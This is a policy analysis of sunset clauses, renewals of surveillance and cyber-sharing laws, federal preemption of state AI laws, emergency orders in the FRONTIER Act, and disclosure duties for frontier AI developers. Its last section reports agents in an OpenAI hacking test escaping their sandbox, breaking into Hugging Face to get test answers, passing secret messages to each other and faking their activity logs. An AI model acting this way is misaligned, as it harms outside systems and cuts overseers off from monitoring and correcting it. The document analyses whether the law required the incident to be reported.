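The 2026 renewal of Section 702 failed. A short extension kept the law in force past April, and the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it to 2029, but the Senate declined to take up the bill. The House then rejected another short extension, 198 to 218, and the power lapsed on 12 June. The Democrats' objection had little to do with how well the surveillance worked. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), they had refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, was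 acting director of national intelligence.

In March 2026 the secret court had reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts read Americans' messages without the approvals required since 2024. The law gave officials 180 days, until 13 September, to publish the ruling or a summary of it. They missed that deadline, but even publication on that date would have come three months after the power expired, too late to inform the renewal vote.

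The lapse has had little practical effect so far, because the same court order allows collection until March 2027. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, thinks renewal this year is possible only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose that approach because legislators could not vote separately on reforms, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026).

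### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Of these cases, this law is the closest to AI incident reporting, because it encourages but does not require companies to tell the government and each other about threats. It shields them from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits, exempts what they share from public-records requests, and overrides conflicting state law.

Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Legislators were working on a replacement, but the government shut down on 1 October and the law lapsed. The bill that reopened the government on 12 November restored it until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It then lapsed again for a few days, until the president signed a funding act on 3 February that renewed it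 until 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the act backdated the renewal to the original expiry.

The funding act changed only the law's expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). In August the Senate voted 90 to 6 for another temporary funding bill, which extended the law to 11 December, as MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reports. The House agreed in September. The law has now lapsed twice by accident and been extended three times without other changes.

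There is little evidence of what companies did during the gaps. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the effect of the first lapse on data sharing "appears to have been limited", but gives no figures. Lawyers at Perkins Coie described the period as one of legal uncertainty. The savings clause protected information that companies had shared before the law expired, but a company sharing something new in October 2025 couldn't know that Congress would later backdate the protection. Six weeks may also have been too short for many companies to change their habits.

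Hardly anyone in Congress openly opposes the law's purpose. The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants free speech provisions added, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Supporters have tried to extend the law through other bills. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035, as Roll Call reported, and the House put a similar extension in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked for the House's extension to stay in the final version. But the Senate had failed in July to start debate on its own defence bill, partly because of a dispute over military action in Iran.

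In late November the cyber information-sharing law was still due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Another lapse would also threaten Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software weaknesses that AI makes easier to exploit. Industry groups say Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections.

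### Why some expiry dates produced reviews

The most important difference is whether someone was assigned to review the law before the deadline. Texas has permanent staff, a list of questions and a schedule that starts well over a year before the legislature votes. By the time the Lottery Commission's bills failed, legislators already had a public report on the agency's problems. Congress leaves the review to committees that have other business, and it can postpone the deadline.

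Required reports helped when the public could read them before the vote. The section 215 audits and the classified briefings had much less effect than the Snowden leak. This suggests that confidential reports to an agency or a committee would help a renewal decision less than published ones, though officials can't publish everything about surveillance.

Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill makes it easier to pass but gives legislators less reason to examine the law. It can also make a lapse more likely. The information-sharing law expired in October 2025 because its renewal was tied to government funding, which lapsed too. The defence bill that might have extended it by ten years was caught in a dispute about Iran.

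Some laws also make a lapse less disruptive, which reduces the pressure on legislators to act. Texas gives an agency a year to close, and the court order on Section 702 still has months to run.

### What the cases can tell us about AI laws

The 2025 lapse of the information-sharing law had limited effect, but this doesn't show that a lapse in AI incident reporting would be harmless. Companies shared threat data voluntarily because they wanted warnings from others, so they had a reason to continue after the law lapsed. A developer that reports critical safety incidents only because the law requires it could stop the day the duty ends.

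The politics of renewing an AI reporting duty would also differ. Dozens of business groups are lobbying to renew the 2015 law because it protects their members, and the agencies that Texas reviews generally want to survive. AI developers might lobby just as hard to renew federal preemption of state AI laws, but probably not to renew a reporting duty.

A 12-year cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI. Reviews using the Texas method could happen more often, since each takes only three to eight months, but a state would need staff who understand the technology. The three states with frontier AI laws also have different histories with sunset laws. In 2002 McMurtry listed California among the states with active sunset laws and New York among those that had never had one, while the records for Illinois conflicted. New York does, however, attach expiry dates to individual laws.

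Reviewers would also find it harder to judge whether an AI law had worked. A Texas reviewer can count the complaints a licensing board receives and the months it takes to resolve them. The frontier AI laws aim to prevent disasters that may be very rare, so three years without one might have happened even without the law. Reviewers would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as near misses and the quality of developers' safety tests.

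## Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

The most disputed expiry date in American AI policy was on preemption in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would preempt state law on fewer subjects but with no end date. Its emergency orders against individual developers would expire after short periods. Legislators in Utah, Washington and Brussels have also set time limits on AI offices, waivers and rule-making powers.

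### The three-year block on state laws

The June draft would have barred states for three years from passing, keeping in effect or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft defined development broadly, as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment".

Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed two California laws that the block would cover, AB 2013 on training data and part of SB 942 on watermarks in AI-generated content. According to the same document, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalising a law from preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would not override the state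 frontier laws. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of development, since those laws mostly concern what a developer does before it releases a model.

The draft would have left alone general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and rules on how people use or deploy AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. For example, a state law requiring chatbot companies to tell users they were talking to a machine would probably have been unaffected. If the law also required companies to train their models not to encourage self-harm, a company could have argued that this requirement regulated development.

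This was still much narrower than the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. The table compares it with the other preemption proposals.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Main exceptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws that facilitate AI | Ten years, with five offered as a compromise |
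| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | General laws, common-law claims, rules on use and deployment | Three years unless Congress renewed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement | No end date |
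| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | State laws less protective than the federal one | State laws more protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released |

DLA Piper reports that the draft's disclosure and audit duties, like its preemption of state laws, would have ended after three years. Roll Call reports the same limit for the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that would have run the system. If Congress had done nothing, developers' protection from state laws and their federal duties would have ended at about the same time.

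Tying the expiry of the federal duties to that of preemption avoids a period in which developers would have faced neither federal nor state rules on catastrophic risk, if the duties had expired first, or both, if preemption had. It also would have given a developer that wanted to keep state rules preempted a reason to support renewing the audits, which it might otherwise have let lapse.

### What happens to a state law when the block ends

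Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law displaced by federal bankruptcy law applied again once Congress repealed the federal law, without Louisiana having to reenact it. California's SB 53 would presumably have become enforceable again in the same way.

If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 March 2027, California could have resumed requiring a transparency report for each new frontier model on 1 March 2030. If a developer had released a model in June 2028 without the report that SB 53 requires, and the state attorney general sued in 2030, the developer would argue that California had no power over the release when it happened. That seems the better argument, but a sentence in the draft could have prevented the lawsuit.

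The state laws would also have been out of date when the block ended. California could not have updated its rules on model development during the block, so SB 53 would have resumed with its 2027 thresholds and definitions. Legislators might have tried to pass amendments that took effect only when the block ended, but developers could have argued that the draft barred those too. New York and Illinois would also have had to restart the registers in which large developers file information about their ownership.

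### The objections and the sponsors' reply

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of the signatories was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. He said at a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported.

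Safety groups objected too. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours of its release.

Some of the criticism overstated what the draft would have done. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". But it would have left generally applicable laws in place, including most civil rights and consumer protection statutes. Its duties for frontier AI closely followed those of the three states, and it would have required large developers to hire licensed outside auditors twice a year,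 which none of the states does. Its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents was weaker than those of New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours. Developers would have had 15 days, as in California.

The state lawmakers' prediction about lawsuits is harder to dismiss. A company could sue over any law near the line between development and deployment, and the case might take up much of the three years. Even if the state won, it might be able to enforce its law for only a few months of that period.

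The technology industry generally wants one national standard, and the draft preempted too little state law to create one. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained at the December panel about state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can keep to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. The June draft would have left most such rules in place, because they concern how companies offer a product. NetChoice, another industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime".

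CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers roughly a decade, so it is of little use for judging a block that would end after three years and leave most rules on AI products in place.

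The sponsors replied that AI models built in one state affect people in all 50, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Trahan's office added that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. Neither point answers Fiefia's complaint, since attorneys general would enforce rules that their own legislatures could not update. The White House had different doubts, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

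### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act does not include the June draft's three-year limit. Section 9, which deals with state laws, is the last section of the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and it has no expiry date. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't mention one either. Some later coverage, including Keith's report of Fiefia's remarks, mistakenly attributes the three-year term to the new bill.

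The narrower scope won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed the bill after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, according to Lori Trahan's office. California's training-data law would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. State protections for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably survive too, because they are not among the three subjects the section lists. Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, so employees would depend on those state laws.

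Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. The bill does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new because they have applied since January 2026. A developer would answer that the word covers any duty beyond those in the federal act, and point to the sponsors' summary, which names SB 53 as a target. Judges usually give a law's text more weight than a summary of it, so California would have a real chance of keeping its law. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

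The subjects on which the bill blocks state laws don't quite match the federal duties either. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so states could probably still require the developer of a smaller model to publish its safety tests. But the part of section 9 on incident reporting covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model. If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the federal act would not require the developer to report the theft, because the model is below the 10^26 threshold, and section 9 would probably prevent a state from requiring a report. If the Commerce Department later raised the threshold, more models would fall into this gap.

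The bill would also leave a gap between preempting state laws and replacing them. It sets no start date for preemption, so preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to set up the federal system for reporting incidents, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) might start judging whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate even later, because that duty begins a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office.

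An expiry date would not close either gap. Congress could close the first by limiting the incident-reporting block to frontier models, and the second by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty applies. The delay would be a sunrise clause of the kind Frazier recommends, but applied to the preemption rather than the duties.

The bill has made little visible progress since the summer. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July and it was still in committee in early September. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to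 her changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so she may not need him to get a new version through the House.

A time limit would matter less under the floor preemption in Trahan's outline, because a state could respond to a new risk at any time by passing a stricter law. Deciding which law is stricter would be difficult, however. New York, for example, allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. New York's limit is higher for a repeat violation that lasts one day. For one that lasts 30 days, the federal limit is $30 million, and New York's might be lower or higher depending on how courts count violations. The federal law would have to specify who compares the laws, and whether they compare whole laws or one duty at a time.

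Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), suggested a simpler approach at the December panel. Under his proposal, Congress would match the strongest state protections, and courts would set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. Companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules, but those rules would differ less.

### The White House campaign against state laws

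Executive Order 14365 set up the Justice Department task force and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order did not preempt any state law by itself.

A year after the order, the task force has not won a ruling that a state AI law is invalid. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the act before any such ruling. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not the only cause, because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original act in 2025, before the executive order.

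The disclosure standard has made no visible headway. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House legislative framework from March and the Federal Trade Commission's draft statement. The closest thing to a federal disclosure rule is a June 2026 executive order under which some developers can voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release so that officials can test them for security risks.

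Pressure on individual legislators may have had more effect. Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

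This kind of pressure does not always work. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May although CCIA had asked him to veto it, and Illinois passed its frontier law despite the president's threat. A federal preemption statute would bind every state, whatever its politics, so the industry still has good reason to want one.

### Emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the clearest example of a sunset in a current AI bill. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. An initial, provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

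Suppose that in early 2028 a developer's newest model starts breaking into outside computer networks without any human instruction, and could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer keeps using the model internally. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose agreement is not required, and preliminarily decides that the risk is imminent. Normally the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step, but must explain why in writing and must promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

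The order must identify the model, describe the dangerous conduct and the restrictions, and state what has to happen for the Secretary to lift them. Unless it provides otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on the model's outputs.

| Date in the example | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
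| 11 March | The developer applies for an expedited hearing on the last day allowed |
| 10 April | The Secretary rules on the application on the last day allowed |
| 12 April | The Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed on this day without a final order |
| 11 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has made a new finding |
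| 9 October | A renewal for the full 90 days lapses, unless the Secretary renews it again |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. The provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary rules, so a quick ruling shortens it. If the Secretary had ruled on 20 March, the final order would have been due by 27 March.

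The Secretary cannot get around the 45-day limit by issuing one provisional order after another, because a second order against the same conduct must rest on materially different facts. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a written finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must publish the finding, with redactions, and send it to Congress within three days.

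This requirement makes the expiry date more useful than those on the surveillance powers, which Congress often extended without examining how the agencies were using them. The Secretary can also renew an order without a vote in Congress, so a crowded legislative calendar is less likely to end one that is still needed. But the same official issues and renews the order, and may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

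The developer can try to end an order early by asking the Secretary to rescind it. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must rescind the order if the developer has met the stated conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. The developer can also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

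Provisional orders get much less scrutiny. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review one until the Secretary has issued a final order. If a provisional order lapses without a final one, the developer may have stopped using its main product for 45 days with no way to challenge the decision in court. The Secretary would not have to publish the provisional order either, although the congressional committees would receive a copy. The sponsors could let a developer challenge a provisional order after it lapses, which would not slow the government's response to an emergency.

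A company that violates an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the time limits would bind the White House too. The Secretary's power to issue the orders has no expiry date, so Congress would have to act to remove it.

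### Time limits on programmes and rule-making powers

The rest of the FRONTIER Act relies on review clauses and regular reports. The Under Secretary would review the rules for frontier AI frameworks every year and, from January 2028, send Congress an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry.

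One duty in the bill is closer to an expiring licence. A large frontier developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement, renewed every year, that identifies the company and its main owners. However, renewal would not depend on the developer's safety record. The penalty for not having a current statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

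Two Senate bills from September 2025 would put expiry dates on federal programmes. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers of advanced models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme and the developers' duty to take part in it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed the programme.

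The SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The rules would apply again when a waiver expired, so the company would have to justify each renewal.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. In 2025, legislators extended it to 1 July 2027. Fiefia's bill would have permanently required developers to send incident reports to the same office, so if the 2024 law had lapsed, the state would have needed to find someone else to receive them.

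Article 97 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to update parts of the act, including the computing thresholds for general-purpose models with systemic risk, for five years from 1 August 2024. Sunset clauses usually end a power unless lawmakers renew it, but this one renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the period ends.

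Parliament and the Council have until about 1 May 2029 to object to the renewal. By then they will have the Commission's report on its use of the power, which is due nine months before the period ends. But under Article 112 the first general evaluation of the act is not due until 2 August 2029, the day after the power renews. Parliament and the Council can still revoke the power at any time after reading the evaluation, but that would take a new decision. Setting the evaluation deadline in late 2028 would let them read it before the power renews.

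## What frontier developers must disclose about safety testing

Legislators who have to renew or amend a frontier AI law will depend heavily on what developers tell them. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to produce a frontier AI framework, a transparency report for each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents. Developers publish the framework and the transparency reports, and send the internal-use summaries and incident reports to a state agency in confidence.

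Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a model in January 2028. Its staff begin using the model in June, outside testers in August, and customers in October. All three states would treat the company as a large frontier developer because its revenue is above $500 million. It has also spent $3 billion on AI over three years, so it would count as large under the federal FRONTIER Act if Congress passed the bill.

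### The frontier AI framework

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A large company training its first frontier model must have the framework as soon as training starts, because the act counts anyone who has "initiated the training of" such a model as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would give a newly large developer 90 days to comply.

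The 10^26-operation threshold includes computing power used for later work on the model. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. At the start, coverage depends on how much computing power the company intends to use.

The framework must cover ten topics, none of which requires test results. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

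The states' wording differs slightly. California's framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Illinois uses California's wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date.

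New York's requirement for a detailed description could matter because a developer has to comply with whatever it publishes, which gives it a reason to promise little. If a company promises to test its model for biological risks every month during training, anyone who learns of a missed month can accuse it of breaking the law. They couldn't make that accusation if the company had only promised to test "regularly". That wording would be hard to defend as a detailed description in New York, but might be enough in California.

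The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days of enactment.

A developer can weaken its framework, but in all three states it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company in the example could drop a promised safeguard on 1 October, release the model on 10 October and explain the change on 31 October, so the public might not learn of it until three weeks after the release.

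### The transparency report

The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model to customers. Giving outside testers access to the model in August does not trigger this duty, because all three laws exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Staff use in June does not trigger it either, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party.

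Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. New York's act also imposes these duties on all frontier developers, but its penalties apply only to large ones.

The laws also require a large developer to disclose its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework, but only in "summaries."

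Suppose a company tested whether its model helps untrained people plan a dangerous biological experiment. Of the volunteers who used the model, 36% produced a workable plan, compared with 22% of those who used only a search engine. The company's framework sets the danger threshold at double the search-engine rate, or 44%. In its transparency report, the company writes that the model "remains below our threshold for biological risk".

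That sentence arguably summarizes both the assessment and its result. But readers would not learn how close the model came to the threshold, how many volunteers took part, or whether the company had switched off the model's usual refusals for the test. Without the refusals, the test measures what the model could do for someone who got around them.

The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer ran a safety study three times and reported only the run that came out below the threshold, its summary would probably be misleading. Leaving out the exact figure probably would not, by itself, make a summary misleading.

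Section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, looks stricter. It would require information on "each assessment of catastrophic risk" and "the results of each such assessment". On their own, those words seem to require developers to disclose the 36% and 22% figures. But the list opens with "information relating to the following", and the next paragraph refers to "the summaries described in this subsection". A developer could use both phrases to argue that one sentence is still enough. If the sponsors want figures, they should explicitly require them in the text.

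The word "each" would still prevent a developer from publishing a favourable assessment and leaving out an unfavourable one. However, the bill and the state laws cover only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a worrying result from a researcher's side project might not count.

Both the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require the summaries in a machine-readable format, so outsiders can compare them more easily. The federal bill would let a developer postpone publication if it released a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary. The state laws have no such exception, but they let developers redact some sensitive information.

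### Summaries of risk from internal use

Between June and October, the company's staff would be using an unreleased model. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. The summary goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would go to the Under Secretary.

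A developer can choose another reasonable schedule. California only requires the developer to tell the state in writing, while New York's office and the federal Under Secretary would have to agree to the schedule.

The word "any" creates a loophole, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena, lawyers at the policy institute LawAI, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that such a duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. The state laws close part of the loophole by requiring the framework to cover internal use. A company whose framework promises quarterly assessments has to carry them out.

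These summaries may also be of little use outside the agency that receives them. California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but the provisions do not mention internal-use summaries. New York lets its office share both. Arnold and Llerena call the restrictions confusing because assessments of unreleased models are among the documents most likely to matter for national security.

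All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to summaries under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, though the state would have a good argument that the legislature's intention was obvious.

### Reports of critical safety incidents

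The state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

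Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act removes that condition for loss of control and for the theft of model weights. If thieves copied the weights of the model in the example and nobody was hurt, the company would have to report the theft to the federal government but not to any of the three states.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that the signed law kept the 72-hour deadline. The FRONTIER Act would use the same deadline and test. The three state laws also require, and the FRONTIER Act would require, a developer to alert a suitable authority,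 such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Suppose the company's engineers see strange activity on 3 March, have good reason on 5 March to think that the model has caused an injury, and confirm it on 12 March. A report would be due by 8 March in New York and Illinois. In California, it would be due by 20 March if the company "discovered" the incident on 5 March, or by 27 March if discovery requires certainty. California's act doesn't specify which date applies.

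The incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also require the developer to state whether the incident involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more information by regulation.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Test results required by the states? | FRONTIER Act |
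|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public | Reviewed every year; major changes published within 30 days | No | Commerce Department sets minimum contents |
| Transparency report | The public | At or before release | A summary, from large developers only | "The results of each such assessment" |
| Internal-use summary | A state agency, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A summary of any assessment made | Goes to the Under Secretary |
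| Critical safety incident report | A state agency, in confidence; also the attorney general in Illinois | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No | 72 hours; no injury needed for loss of control or theft of weights |

The public learns about incidents only through annual reports in which officials combine and anonymise the information. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

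### Did the Hugging Face attack have to be reported?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. Hundreds of agents running on those models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

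According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Nobody died or was injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion, so the only possible ground for reporting was deception. Arnold and Llerena examined that ground in July and found each part of it uncertain.

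They noted that public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report on the attack with stronger evidence. According to Mission Local, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

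The exception for tests in California's AI law probably doesn't apply here, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, to the contrary, that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

The remaining condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack with little financial harm and no injuries was too far removed from a disaster. Against that, SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out together. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and the act sets a very high bar for a catastrophe. A judge could reasonably decide either way.

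California officials decided the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

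The New York and Illinois laws would probably not have helped, because they would start from the same definition. Their "reasonable belief" test would require a report earlier in an investigation, but the developer would still need reason to believe that every part of the definition applied. Arnold and Llerena see this as a basic flaw, because officials need the report to judge whether the model was deceptive or the risk had increased.

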